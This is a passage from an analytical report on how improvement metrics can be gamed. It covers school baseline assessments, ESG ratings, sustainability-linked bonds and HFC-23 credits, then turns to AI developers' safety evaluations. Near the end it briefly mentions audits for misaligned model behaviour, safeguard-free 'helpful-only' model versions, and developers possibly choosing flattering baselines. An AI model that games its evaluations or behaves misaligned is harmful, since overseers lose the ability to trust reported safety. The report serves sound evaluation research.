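| Fifth-grade difference minus fourth-grade difference | | | 0.99 |

The final 0.99 points is 5.9% of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. Without the adjustments, Macartney estimated 4.7%. For comparison, earlier studies cited in the manuscript attribute 8% to 15% of a standard deviation to differences between teachers.

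A comparison with schools that end at sixth grade gave estimates of 3.9% to 5.6% after adjustment, but it is weaker evidence. Only 36 of those schools kept the same grades throughout the period, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant when Macartney restricted the analysis to schools that did. The same restriction strengthened the comparison with schools ending at eighth grade.

The estimates measure the difference between types of school, not the whole ratchet effect. They also don't show how deliberate the effect was. About half of it came from teachers who had stayed in the same grade, which suggests less effort in the classroom. The rest came from teachers whom principals had moved to a different grade, and could reflect a change of effort, a reshuffling of talent, or both.

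Macartney's theory adds a lasting benefit to the earlier calculation of the ratchet, in which today's success only raised tomorrow's target. Pupils keep part of what they learn, so good teaching in fourth grade also makes the fifth-grade target easier to reach. Suppose one more point today adds λ to next year's target and γ to next year's score. With a payment of b per point and a discount factor of δ, the point is worth b(1 + δ(γ − λ)) today. If b is $10,000, δ is 0.9 and λ is 1, a point is worth $1,000 if it has no lasting benefit (γ = 0) and $9,100 if γ is 0.9.

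Developers can often reuse safety work, such as a good filter or set of training examples, for the next model, so the ratchet should hurt them less than it hurts a salesperson whose sales start from zero each month. The incentive to hold back would be strongest for work that must be redone for every model, such as manual testing before release. Macartney notes that a payer can remove the distortion by setting λ equal to γ, although this makes later targets easier and may weaken the incentive to meet them.

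### Who sets the starting score?

North Carolina's schools could lower a later target only by letting pupils do worse on a state test, whereas until recently many schools in England could do so by judging pupils more cautiously. England's main measure of progress in primary education tracked pupils from Key Stage 1, at age 7, to Key Stage 2, at age 11. From 2003, teachers rather than outside markers decided the age-7 results. Those results affected schools differently depending on the ages they taught.

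| Type of school | Ages taught | Role of the age-7 result |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Up to 7 | The school's final result |
| Junior | 7 to 11 | A baseline set by another school |
| All-through primary | Up to 11 | A baseline set by the school itself |

Infant schools therefore gained from generous assessments, and primary schools from harsh ones. Junior schools complained that infant schools sent them children with inflated results, which made progress hard to show.

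FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) examined the complaint and mainly blamed the primaries. When outside markers graded the tests, infant schools' results were only slightly higher than primaries'. After teachers took over the marking, the gap widened sharply, apparently because primaries had become stricter rather than because infant schools had become more generous. The gap was widest for the most able children, because primary teachers seldom awarded Level 3, the grade above the expected one.

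Two further comparisons support this reading. Infant and junior schools together achieved about the same progress from age 5 to age 11 as all-through primaries, so the infant schools were probably not exceptionally good, nor the junior schools bad. When authorities merged infant and junior schools into primaries, the age-7 score became a baseline for the merged school, and the infant schools' apparently excellent results faded even though the children and buildings had not suddenly changed.

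Teachers' judgements measurably differed by type of school, but the motive is an inference. Primary school teachers may have a more demanding idea of Level 3 because they also see what 11-year-olds can do. Rebecca Allen, who worked on the analysis, thought that teachers were acting in their schools' interests without instructions from headteachers. Ruth Whymark, a London headteacher quoted in *Are schools altering results* in the education magazine Tes, doubted that schools lowered results on purpose, because inspectors look for progress in every year and would notice a poor result at age 7.

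Other evidence is consistent with infant schools having judged their pupils generously. A small government-funded study in west Cumbria, reported by Tes, suggested that infant schools were exploiting loose rules to raise their results. FFT Education Datalab's *What can we learn from Key Stage 1 scaled scores* (2018) compared teachers' judgements with children's scores on a test taken at the same age. Infant schools gave higher judgements than primaries to children with the same score. Across the whole sample, teachers judged that 77% of pupils met the expected standard in reading, but only 68% did so on the test. This leniency is hard to reconcile with the idea that primaries were marking children far below their true level. The comparison confirms the gap between the two types of school but doesn't show which was right.

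An earlier baseline would be harder for a school's age-7 assessors to influence. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) considered replacing the age-7 result with the age-5 assessment. This would remove some of the disadvantage that junior schools faced. But age-5 scores correlate much less closely with results at age 11, and a junior school's measure would include progress its pupils made at infant school. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide whether to compare a new model with its immediate predecessor or a much older one.

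### A randomised test of baseline gaming

The English government decided in 2014 to measure progress from an assessment at age 4 or 5, soon after children start school in the reception class. Before introducing the assessment, it ran an experiment on whether schools would record lower scores if they knew the scores would be used as a baseline. The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports the results.

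The experiment covered 153 schools and 5,368 pupils, all using the same assessment from Durham University. Researchers told a random half of the schools that the results would count towards accountability, and told the rest that the results were only for teaching and learning. Children averaged 61.8 marks in the accountability schools and 64.5 in the others, a difference of 2.7 marks, or 4.2%.

With more than 5,000 independent pupils, that difference would have been statistically significant. But pupils in one school share teachers, neighbourhoods and assessors, so each additional pupil from the same school adds less information. Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*:

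design effect = 1 + 0.121 × (35.1 − 1) = 5.13

Here 0.121 is the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools, and 35.1 is the average number of pupils per school. The sample was therefore about as informative as 1,050 independent pupils. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6.2 marks to an increase of 0.8, so the result was consistent with both no gaming and a substantial amount of it. Researchers would have needed about 500 schools to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 marks.

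Durham's staff also retested 250 children later in the year. If teachers in the accountability schools had lowered children's starting scores by 2.7 marks, those children should have gained about 2.7 marks more than the others when independent assessors tested them. They gained 13.0 marks, against 12.4 for the others, a difference of 0.6. The retest was also too small to be conclusive, but it gives little support to the gaming explanation.

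In a National Foundation for Educational Research survey reported by Schools Week, 27% of schools said they would definitely hold the new assessment earlier than their previous ones, and another 29% said they might. The foundation's report suggested that some schools could be leaving as much room for progress as possible. A school that tests in the first week of term will record a lower baseline than one that waits, even if it marks every pupil fairly. But schools may have had ordinary reasons for testing early, and the survey didn't measure any effect on scores.

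The current version, the *Reception baseline assessment*, has been compulsory since 2021, and children take it within six weeks of starting. The government will publish the first progress measures based on it in summer 2028. Until then, nobody can compare schools' baselines with the progress they later claim.

The design of the reception baseline assessment limits some kinds of manipulation. A computer marks some answers, and most questions have a single correct answer. According to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Reception baseline assessment* (2026), schools never see the scores, which stay in a national database for seven years. The agency withholds them mainly to prevent schools from grouping children by score and to protect nurseries from being judged. The agency's list of possible unintended consequences doesn't include deliberately low baselines. Withholding the scores wouldn't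 prevent those anyway, because the staff member who gives the assessment also marks many of the spoken answers.

Official investigations have so far found no manipulation of the baseline. The Standards and Testing Agency's *2025 maladministration report* (2026) lists 23 concerns about the baseline in 2024, 22 of them from monitoring visits, and investigators upheld none. The agency stopped requiring visits the following year and received no allegations. It investigated more than 600 cases a year involving assessments at age 11, where schools are tempted to raise scores. Many of those reports came from external markers, who see pupils' written answers. Nobody outside the school hears a four-year-old's spoken answers, so the lack of allegations is weak evidence that teachers mark the baseline accurately.

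### From thousands of schools to a few AI developers

AI evaluators can add prompts to a test more easily than a school can add pupils to a class, but they can't easily measure how much noise remains. Kane and Staiger could estimate a correlation of −0.37 between successive changes because they had results for about a thousand schools. With ten developers, the 95% confidence interval around the same figure would run from about −0.8 to 0.3, which is too wide to be of much use to an evaluator.

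Researchers also detected holding back and low baselines by comparing large groups of schools with different incentives. There are no comparable groups of leading AI developers. Most schools use a state or national test, whereas AI developers often write, run and grade their own, which gives them more freedom than English primary teachers had.

Developers' incentives are more mixed, though. A safety result in a system card is the final result for one model and the baseline for the next, so a developer has the incentives of both an infant school and a primary school. As long as customers and regulators look mainly at the current result, the developer has reason to mark itself generously, as junior schools accused infant schools of doing. If a payer begins to reward improvement, the developer gains more from a harsh first assessment. England's experience suggests that the same test could then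 produce different scores even if the safety it is supposed to measure had not changed, and that outside marking would limit the difference.

Outside marking is also more practical for AI than for schools. England had 16,588 primary schools eligible to give the reception baseline in 2024–25, and its testing agency dropped compulsory visits partly because they were a burden. An auditor could examine every leading AI developer in depth, and could repeat the baseline test years later if the developer had kept the original model and its safeguards. Durham's staff could not do this with children, because by the time they retested them, both groups had learned enough to gain 12 or 13 marks.

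## Company records: ESG ratings, sustainability-linked debt and carbon credits

MSCI, the world's largest provider of ESG ratings, grades companies and the investment funds that own their shares and bonds. Until April 2023, its fund grades combined a level metric with an improvement metric. A fund scored well if it held companies with good ESG ratings, and it earned a bonus if those companies' ratings were rising.

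### A bonus for rising ratings

MSCI (2021) described the calculation in three steps. It first averaged the scores of a fund's holdings, on a scale from 0 to 10, giving larger holdings more weight. It then worked out an adjustment:

adjustment = share of the fund in companies with rising ratings − share in companies with falling ratings − share in laggards

Laggards were companies with either of the two lowest of the seven grades, B and CCC. Finally, it multiplied:

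fund score = average score × (1 + adjustment)

The adjustment could lower a fund's score as well as raise it. In MSCI's example, the average score was 5.83, with 12% of the fund in companies with rising ratings, 8% in companies with falling ratings and 20% in laggards. The resulting adjustment of −16% cut the score to 4.89 and the grade from A to BBB.

Two invented funds show how the bonus could reverse a ranking.

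| | Fund F | Fund G |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of holdings | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Share in companies with rising ratings | 25% | 5% |
| Share in laggards or companies with falling ratings | 5% | 5% |
| Adjustment | +20% | 0% |
| Score and grade with the adjustment | 8.8 (AAA) | 8.0 (AA) |
| Score and grade without it | 7.3 (AA) | 8.0 (AA) |

Fund F owned weaker companies on average but received the higher grade. The formula counted the companies' improvement twice, once in their current scores and again in the adjustment.

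Upgrades from a very low grade could also raise a fund's adjustment the most. If a company making up 10% of the fund rose from B to BB, the adjustment rose by 20 percentage points, because the company stopped counting as a laggard and began counting as improving. A rise from A to AA added only 10 points. But fund managers had no reason to hold laggards until they improved, because laggards lowered the adjustment in the meantime and managers could buy them just after the upgrade.

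The bonus stopped distinguishing between funds once most companies were improving. *Enhancements to MSCI's Fund ESG Ratings* (Mahmood, 2023) reports that about 73% of the funds MSCI covered had a positive adjustment in December 2022, while InvestmentNews' *ESG downgrades show complicated nature of sustainability ratings* (2023) put the share at nearly two-thirds. Over the year to February 2023, companies in every industry sector had, on average, improved how they managed environmental and social risks, and many were also disclosing more. Even funds that tracked a broad market index had high grades, and MSCI's clients complained that ratings were drifting upward.

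MSCI removed the whole adjustment at the end of April 2023, leaving the plain weighted average. It expected to downgrade about 31,000 funds. InvestmentNews' *MSCI to downgrade ESG ratings on over 30,000 funds* (2023) reported MSCI's estimates of the new distribution of fund ratings.

| Fund grade | Share of funds before | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | About 20% | 0.2% |
| AA | Almost 33% | Just over 22% |
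| A | Just over 17% | About 44% |
| BBB | 21% | About 26% |

Alongside this change, MSCI lowered the required share of a bond fund's holdings with ESG ratings from 65% to 50%, which it expected to bring in about 8,200 more funds. It also planned to rate funds that follow an index through swaps (contracts that pay the index's return) by the companies in the index rather than the collateral the fund holds.

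Neither change can explain why AAA funds nearly disappeared. The managers of swap-based funds had another six months to supply the data. Adding 8,200 bond funds to the roughly 53,000 funds that MSCI covered in 2021 would reduce the AAA share only from 20% to about 17%, even if none of the added funds were rated AAA. The boundaries between grades also stayed the same, with AAA starting at about 8.6 both in 2021 and in the method that MSCI (2023) published in July.

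Almost all of the expected fall therefore came from removing the adjustment. The figures are from simulations using funds' March 2023 holdings and show the net effect of ending both the bonus and the deductions. A fund with many laggards could have gained from the change.

The measure was biased, but there is no sign of deliberate manipulation. The bonus went to funds, so companies had no direct reason to start with a poor rating, and MSCI designed the formula openly. Scores on an AI safety index with a similar bonus would also drift upwards if most models improved every year, and the top grade would gradually stop identifying the safest models.

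### What earned an upgrade

The fund bonus was only as informative as the company upgrades behind it. In 2021, Bloomberg reporters examined 155 upgrades that MSCI gave companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between January 2020 and June 2021. MSCI cited an absolute cut in emissions as a key reason for only one of them. Companies could also earn upgrades by adopting an anti-corruption policy, surveying their employees every year or setting an emissions target. Environmental factors made up 26% of the reasons cited, and most of those were about whether companies had enough water for their own operations.

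Some companies were upgraded without doing even that much. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) quotes the reporters as writing that many had gained by "surfing the wave of methodology changes, reweightings, or similar tweaks". Ilango (2023) wrote in a Project Syndicate commentary that as many as half of the companies were upgraded because of changes in method.

Reweighting alone can produce such an upgrade. Suppose a company scores 7 for its treatment of workers and 3 for its emissions. With equal weights, its overall score is 5.0. If the rater later gives 80% of the weight to the treatment of workers, the score rises to 6.2, even though the company has changed nothing. Applying the new weights to last year's data gives 6.2 for both years and removes the false improvement. MSCI's summary of its fund formula includes no exception for such upgrades, so a change of method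 could apparently raise a company's rating and earn a bonus for the funds that held it.

MSCI did not dispute that its ratings measure the risk the world poses to a company, and it defended this approach as the most relevant to the company's finances. For that purpose, a large emitter is a problem mainly when strict regulation is likely, and a policy against money laundering may deserve an upgrade because it reduces the risk of a fine. The single emissions cut among 155 upgrades therefore doesn't prove that MSCI measured financial risk badly. It does show that investors couldn't treat a rising rating as evidence of falling emissions. (Bloomberg's parent company also sells ESG ratings and competes with MSCI.)

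Removing the improvement bonus did not address this mismatch. Impact Cubed, an ESG data company, said the reduced fund scores were still much too high. It cited an AA-rated natural resources fund and calculated that nearly 70% of the revenue behind the fund came from environmentally harmful activities.

### How investors and companies respond to a changed rating

An upgrade can attract investors even when only the rater's method has changed. After MSCI bought another ratings business in 2010, it changed how it collected data, which raised some companies' ratings and lowered others'. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* describes a study that compared these companies with others whose ratings had not changed. The upgraded companies gained 16.9% more individual shareholders, while the downgraded ones had no significant loss. Institutional investors as a group hardly reacted.

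Funds that promise to invest by ESG criteria seem to react to changes in ESG ratings. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* found that a purely mechanical increase in a company's rating made these funds more likely to invest in it, though funds that already owned it did not buy more.

Companies can therefore gain by managing their ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked for signs of this in monthly data from Sustainalytics, another large rater, between 2009 and 2019. Sustainalytics scored each company on dozens of criteria and combined these raw scores using weights that it sometimes changed. When it increased a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' raw scores on that criterion rose in the same month by about 14% of a typical change. The comparison allowed for each company's usual performance on the criterion, general improvement in its ratings and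 trends across all companies on that criterion.

Real reform would rarely happen within a month. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also found that the part of the scores that moved with the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the following year. They found little evidence that it predicted how companies handled toxic chemicals over the following two years.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia considered whether Sustainalytics had simply changed its scoring when it changed its weights. That would explain why raw scores became more volatile at those times, but not why they rose when a weight increased. They think it more likely that companies influenced the rater, which sent each one a draft report and invited corrections. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, where a company could quickly write a new policy, and for companies with more ESG-focused investors.

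This pattern suggests deliberate effort more strongly than the MSCI upgrades do, but that effort is still inferred from timing, because the study has no data on what companies told Sustainalytics. The companies also seem to have raised their current scores, whereas a company trying to exploit an improvement metric would want a low score first.

ESG ratings appear to have little effect on how companies behave. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, found that after a rating change companies adjusted only their governance practices, and that neither upgrades nor downgrades had a significant effect on their capital spending.

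Some ratings may also credit companies for improvements they have not yet made. Bams and van der Kroft (2022) found that high ratings from three large providers were associated with worse sustainability performance, because companies promised improvements that they had not made even up to 15 years later. They argue that cheaper capital gives companies a reason to inflate their ratings this way. An evaluator who credits an AI developer for a planned safeguard takes the same risk, and can avoid it by waiting until the safeguard is running.

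### Rewriting the past

An improvement metric also depends on the earlier score staying unchanged. Refinitiv, a leading provider of ESG scores, revised its method in 2020 and applied the new version to past years too. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) explains that the old method gave a company half of the maximum score for any item it did not report, while the new one gave it zero.

This can make better disclosure look like better conduct. Suppose a score covers ten equally weighted items, and a company reports six of them, earning 70 out of 100 on each. The old method gives the four unreported items 50 each, for an overall score of 62. The new method gives them zero, for an overall score of 42. Two years later the company reports all ten items, earning 70 on the same six and 50 on the other four, so both methods score it at 62. The original history shows no improvement, while the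 rewritten one shows a gain of 20 points, even if the company has run its factories the same way throughout.

Rewarding disclosure may be sensible, and the 2020 revision removed an odd advantage for companies that did not disclose. But a score that rises because a company disclosed more does not show that its conduct changed. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* reports that the companies whose scores the revision lowered most later improved them, although that trend may have begun before the revision.

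Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner compared copies of Refinitiv's data downloaded at different times. According to MIT Sloan's (2022) summary, the median overall score for the same companies and years was 18% lower in the September 2020 copy than in the September 2018 one. If a company's past score is revised down by 18%, from 50 to 41, and it scores 55 today, its measured improvement grows from 5 points to 14.

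Scores continued to change after the 2020 revision. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 85% of companies' scores changed, mostly by small amounts, and Refinitiv made no public announcement.

The rewriting also changed the apparent link between scores and profits. In the new version, companies that had performed better in a given year tended to receive higher environmental and social scores for that year. High scores predicted higher stock returns in the rewritten data, whereas buying companies with high scores in the original data would have brought no significant gain. Investors could not have used the rewritten scores at the time. *Is ESG a Sideshow?* (Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova, 2025) warns that restated scores could also lead researchers to believe that higher ratings cause companies to accumulate assets.

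Berg pointed out that a data provider has a commercial incentive to make its scores look useful to investors. The link between higher returns and higher rewritten scores is consistent with that motive, but a change in the treatment of missing data could also alter many scores without anyone intending this result. The comparison shows that the historical scores changed and that the change mattered, but not whether it was deliberate.

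Whoever keeps the records can therefore create a weak baseline later by revising old results, even if nobody underperformed on the original test. For AI evaluations, a dated copy of each original result would reveal the change. An evaluator with a good reason to correct old scores could publish both versions and calculate improvement with one method throughout.

### Did MSCI hold ratings still?

A rater can also distort measured improvement by delaying rating changes. In 2026, Berg, Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli accused MSCI of doing this in a working paper, *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*. They studied monthly ratings of around 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022. They used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct the score each company should have received and compared it with the one MSCI gave.

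MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) reports that MSCI's published scores clustered just short of the boundaries at which a company's grade would change. Reconstructed scores from before the review by MSCI's internal committees showed no such clustering, so the researchers concluded that the committees had introduced it. The researchers suggest that MSCI wanted to spare its clients the cost of reshuffling their portfolios, and that it also tended to keep its ratings in line with competitors' ratings.

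The suppressed changes may have mattered to investors. When a downgrade went through, the company's stock fell by an average of 2.8% over the next year, but the researchers found no such fall after a suppressed downgrade.

MSCI (2026) rejected the paper's claims. It said the researchers could not fully reproduce its scores, partly because some parameters can change during the year and partly because they had not accounted for a 2020 update to the method. It also said that its analysts cannot see competitors' ESG scores and that committees review changes only in limited, defined cases. MSCI published the distribution of its scores for about 9,000 companies and other issuers in April 2026, which showed no systematic clustering near the boundaries.

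That distribution can't settle a dispute about the years from 2014 to 2022. MSCI also says that it found any such patterns in the past and dealt with them through published updates, which comes close to accepting that some existed. Its objection to the reconstruction is more serious, because any mistake in the researchers' version of the formula would look like a committee adjustment. Random mistakes would not tend to cluster scores on the safe side of each boundary, but a mistake related to the boundaries might. MSCI says its clients can obtain the scores from before any committee adjustment, so someone could repeat the test without reconstructing them.

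Both sides cite similar rates of rating changes. The researchers found that the grade changed in 24.3% of 129,702 yearly company records that went through a committee reassessment, and MSCI says that at least 25% of its ratings change each year. Neither figure shows how many ratings should have changed. Upgrades outnumbered downgrades by 20,588 to 10,944, which the researchers read as a sign of upward bias. The imbalance could also reflect real improvement or fuller disclosure, as MSCI reported for companies in 2022 and 2023.

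If the researchers are right, the committees acted deliberately to keep ratings stable, not to manufacture progress. An improvement metric would then miss real gains by companies held just below a boundary and declines by companies held just above it. Using the underlying scores instead of letter grades would avoid some of these errors, provided the committees had not altered those scores too.

### Loans and bonds with sustainability targets

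ESG ratings affect a company's costs through investors, whereas *sustainability-linked* bonds and loans tie borrowing costs to improvement by contract. The borrower picks a baseline year, a target date and a measure such as greenhouse gas emissions. If it misses the target, a bond usually pays investors a higher interest rate from then on. Loans often include both a small discount for meeting the target and a small surcharge for missing it. Unlike with a green bond, the borrower can spend the money on anything.

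The Italian energy company Enel issued the first sustainability-linked bond in 2019. It promised to raise the renewable share of its generating capacity from about 46% to 55% by the end of 2021, or pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest.

The borrower usually proposes both the baseline and the target, so it can choose a baseline year that it already knows will make the target easy to meet. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2018, 110,000 in 2019 and 95,000 in 2020. In 2021 it issues a bond and promises to cut emissions 15% from 2019 levels by 2025. The target is 93,500 tonnes, so the company had already made about nine-tenths of the promised cut before it issued the bond. Measured from 2020, the promised cut is less than 2%.

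In 2022, Bloomberg News examined more than 100 sustainability-linked bonds worth almost €70 billion and judged that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met. This journalistic assessment of the targets' ambition doesn't show that companies had raised their emissions beforehand to create a higher baseline. They may have picked convenient measures, or issued these bonds because they already expected to do well.

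The penalty for missing a target can also be weak. Suppose a company borrows €500 million for ten years and must pay an extra 0.25 points of interest in the last three if it misses its target. Missing it costs €1.25 million a year, or €3.75 million in total. If investors accept a rate 0.1 points lower from the start because they like the sustainability label, the company saves €500,000 a year, or €5 million over ten years. It therefore saves €1.25 million overall even if it misses the target. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, found that issuers in the early market could often save more than the largest possible penalty. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, pointed out that issuers can also reduce the penalty by setting a late target date, so that few higher payments remain, or by keeping the right to repay the bond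 early.

Not every target has been a formality, though, and some companies have had to pay more interest after missing theirs. Greece's Public Power Corporation promised to cut its emissions by 40% between 2019 and the end of 2022, fell a few points short and had to pay an extra half a percentage point of interest. Enel missed a later target for 2023, when it emitted 160 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity against a target of 148, and its interest payments rose on several bonds. Europe's energy crisis made both targets harder to reach, so the misses don't prove that the targets were ambitious when they were set.

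The market's voluntary principles recommend that issuers publish at least three years of past results where they can. In the invented example, an investor with those figures could see that 2019 was an unusually bad year. AI developers who promise an improvement could likewise publish the results of several earlier models along with the baseline.

### Plants that made more waste gas to destroy

The clearest evidence of companies worsening a baseline on purpose comes from carbon credits for HFC-23. This gas is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for some plastics. Under the accounting rules of the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many plants in developing countries had released the gas into the air because no law required them to destroy it.

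The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, let such plants earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries could buy the credits to meet their emission limits. Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, estimated that the credits would bring in about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

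The baseline was the amount of waste gas a plant would have released without the scheme. A plant could influence its baseline by changing how much gas it produced. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and credits sell for €10 each.

| Waste gas as a share of HCFC-22 output | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 tonnes | 1.755 million | €17.6 million |
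| 3% | 300 tonnes | 3.51 million | €35.1 million |

The plant doubles its income from credits by running the process less efficiently. If the plant destroys all the gas, none reaches the air in either case. But the extra 1.755 million credits correspond to no real reduction, and the buyers can use them to emit that much more elsewhere.

The scheme's designers had foreseen this, so they limited the HCFC-22 output that could earn credits to a plant's past production, and the credited share of waste gas to its past value, up to a maximum of 3%. In *Perverse Incentives Under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider used data from all 19 registered projects to check whether the limits worked. At several plants, HCFC-22 production seemed to follow the maximum amount that could earn credits. Two plants produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits and more when they could again.

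That on-and-off pattern is hard to explain as noise or as a badly chosen formula. It shows that those two plants could run with less waste and did so when waste no longer earned credits. The evidence comes from production records rather than managers' own words and covers only a minority of the plants, but it points to intent more directly than anything in the ESG records. For plants that merely produced up to the limit, demand for the refrigerant might be part of the explanation.

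Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found a more uniform response in Russia, where the credits came from a separate Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation. Their article, *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, also covered sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. Every project that destroyed either gas raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by doing so. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase that followed the incentive in every project.

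The baseline for these credits resembles a test of an AI model without its safeguards. If someone paid a developer for each harmful response its filter blocked, the developer could earn more by training the underlying model less carefully, even if users saw no difference. The waste-gas plants had unusually strong reasons to produce extra waste, because it was easy to make and the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. Unlike some AI developers, they also had no customers who cared about their baseline.

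In 2011, the body that ran the Clean Development Mechanism lowered the cap on credited waste gas to 1% of output for later crediting periods. The invented plant could then earn at most 1.17 million credits a year, whether its waste gas was 1% or 3% of output. The European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from May 2013.

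## AI developers' published results and outside safety ratings

A large improvement over a baseline is good publicity for AI developers, though it earns them no tradable credits. Their announcements and system cards usually compare a new model with older ones. To judge such a comparison, a reader needs to know the baseline, the test, the sample size and the new model's failure rate.

### OpenAI's claim about sensitive conversations

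In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts a response as unsatisfactory if it does not fully comply with the company's written guidelines, so the total can include minor lapses as well as dangerous answers.

| Reduction in unsatisfactory responses | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
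|---|---|---|---|
| In real use, compared with GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| In hard conversations rated by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| In more than 1,000 hard test conversations per area, graded automatically, compared with GPT-5 as of 15 August | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Failure rate remaining on the automatic tests | 8% | 9% | 3% |

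OpenAI gave no error bars for any of these figures, and no sample size or failure rate for real use. The missing failure rate is the more serious gap. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 of every 100 million users. If one in ten of them received an unsatisfactory response before the update, 5,250 a week would still receive one after a 65% reduction. If the earlier rate was one in a hundred, 525 would. The 65% also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI was introducing at the same time as the new model.

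The clinicians' ratings are more independent than the automatic grades, which are based on the same guidelines OpenAI used in training. But the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, so their ratings can't confirm the improvement over August's GPT-5. The ratings are also imprecise. If half of the 507 responses about emotional reliance came from each model, and GPT-4o failed half the time, the 95% confidence interval around the 42% reduction would run from about 27% to 54%. If GPT-4o instead failed a fifth of the time, the interval would run from about 12% to 62%.

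Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged about 15% of responses at random, pairs would agree about 74% of the time. These errors would shrink the measured gap between two models to about 70% of the true gap, so they would understate an improvement rather than exaggerate it.

Even after the update, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November, recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent AI-related psychosis and suicide and act less adversarially toward alleged victims. This recommendation is consistent with the reported 65% reduction, since a large reduction can still leave too much harm.

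### A test made from the old model's failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. This is a sensible way to find problems, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. But choosing cases this way also gives the old model a low score, which leaves the new one plenty of room to improve.

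Suppose an old model fails in 100 kinds of conversation and a new one fails in 60, including 20 of the same kinds. The new model fails in 40% fewer kinds of conversation. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the new model fails 20 times, a reduction of 80%. On a test made from the new model's 60 failures, the new model fails every time and the old model fails 20 times, so the new model looks three times as bad.

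The results fit this pattern. Between August and October, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test. On the 11 older tests in the same set, the average gain was 5.4 percentage points. OpenAI had also built the older tests around failures, but probably those of earlier models, so the August model had less left to fix. The update also concentrated on mental health and emotional reliance, so real improvement must account for much of the difference.

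With 1,000 conversations, each score has a standard error of less than 1.6 points, so chance can't explain gains this large. Regression to the mean could also have contributed if OpenAI had picked conversations in which the August model had happened to respond badly, then counted those same responses in its score. OpenAI says it ran the new tests on the August model retrospectively, which would remove most of this effect if the model generated new responses.

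Some results got worse. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. On a test of images related to planning attacks, the score fell from 100%, which left no room for improvement, to 99.5%.

### Choosing among earlier models

Anthropic sells several lines of Claude models at once, so a new model can be compared with several earlier ones. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes an automated audit that looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 overall, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported all three comparisons. If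 it had reported only one, readers could have concluded that its models were becoming safer or less safe, depending on which comparison it chose.

Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

The developer's earlier model is the natural baseline for an existing user. A company that has built a product on Opus 5 wants to know what will change if it switches, and a ChatGPT user whose default model changes may want to know whether the new one handles a crisis better. A new customer has no earlier model to replace, so they need to know how safe the model is now.

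A developer can easily report both a model's level of risk and how it compares with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the danger from misaligned behaviour, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Readers might be too alarmed if they saw only the change, or could miss a slow decline in safety if they saw only the level.

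A risk rating can also change when the evaluator learns something new, even if test scores stay the same. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 system card because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A payer that penalised developers for every worse rating would discourage them from admitting uncertainty.

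### Results with and without safeguards

Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for approved customers. For certain tests, Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. A developer can use a version with fewer safeguards to show how much a model could help an attacker, and the public version to show what ordinary users will encounter.

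In this invented comparison, the unprotected version is an easy baseline because almost any filter will improve on it. But its results also show what could happen if the filter fails, so both numbers matter.

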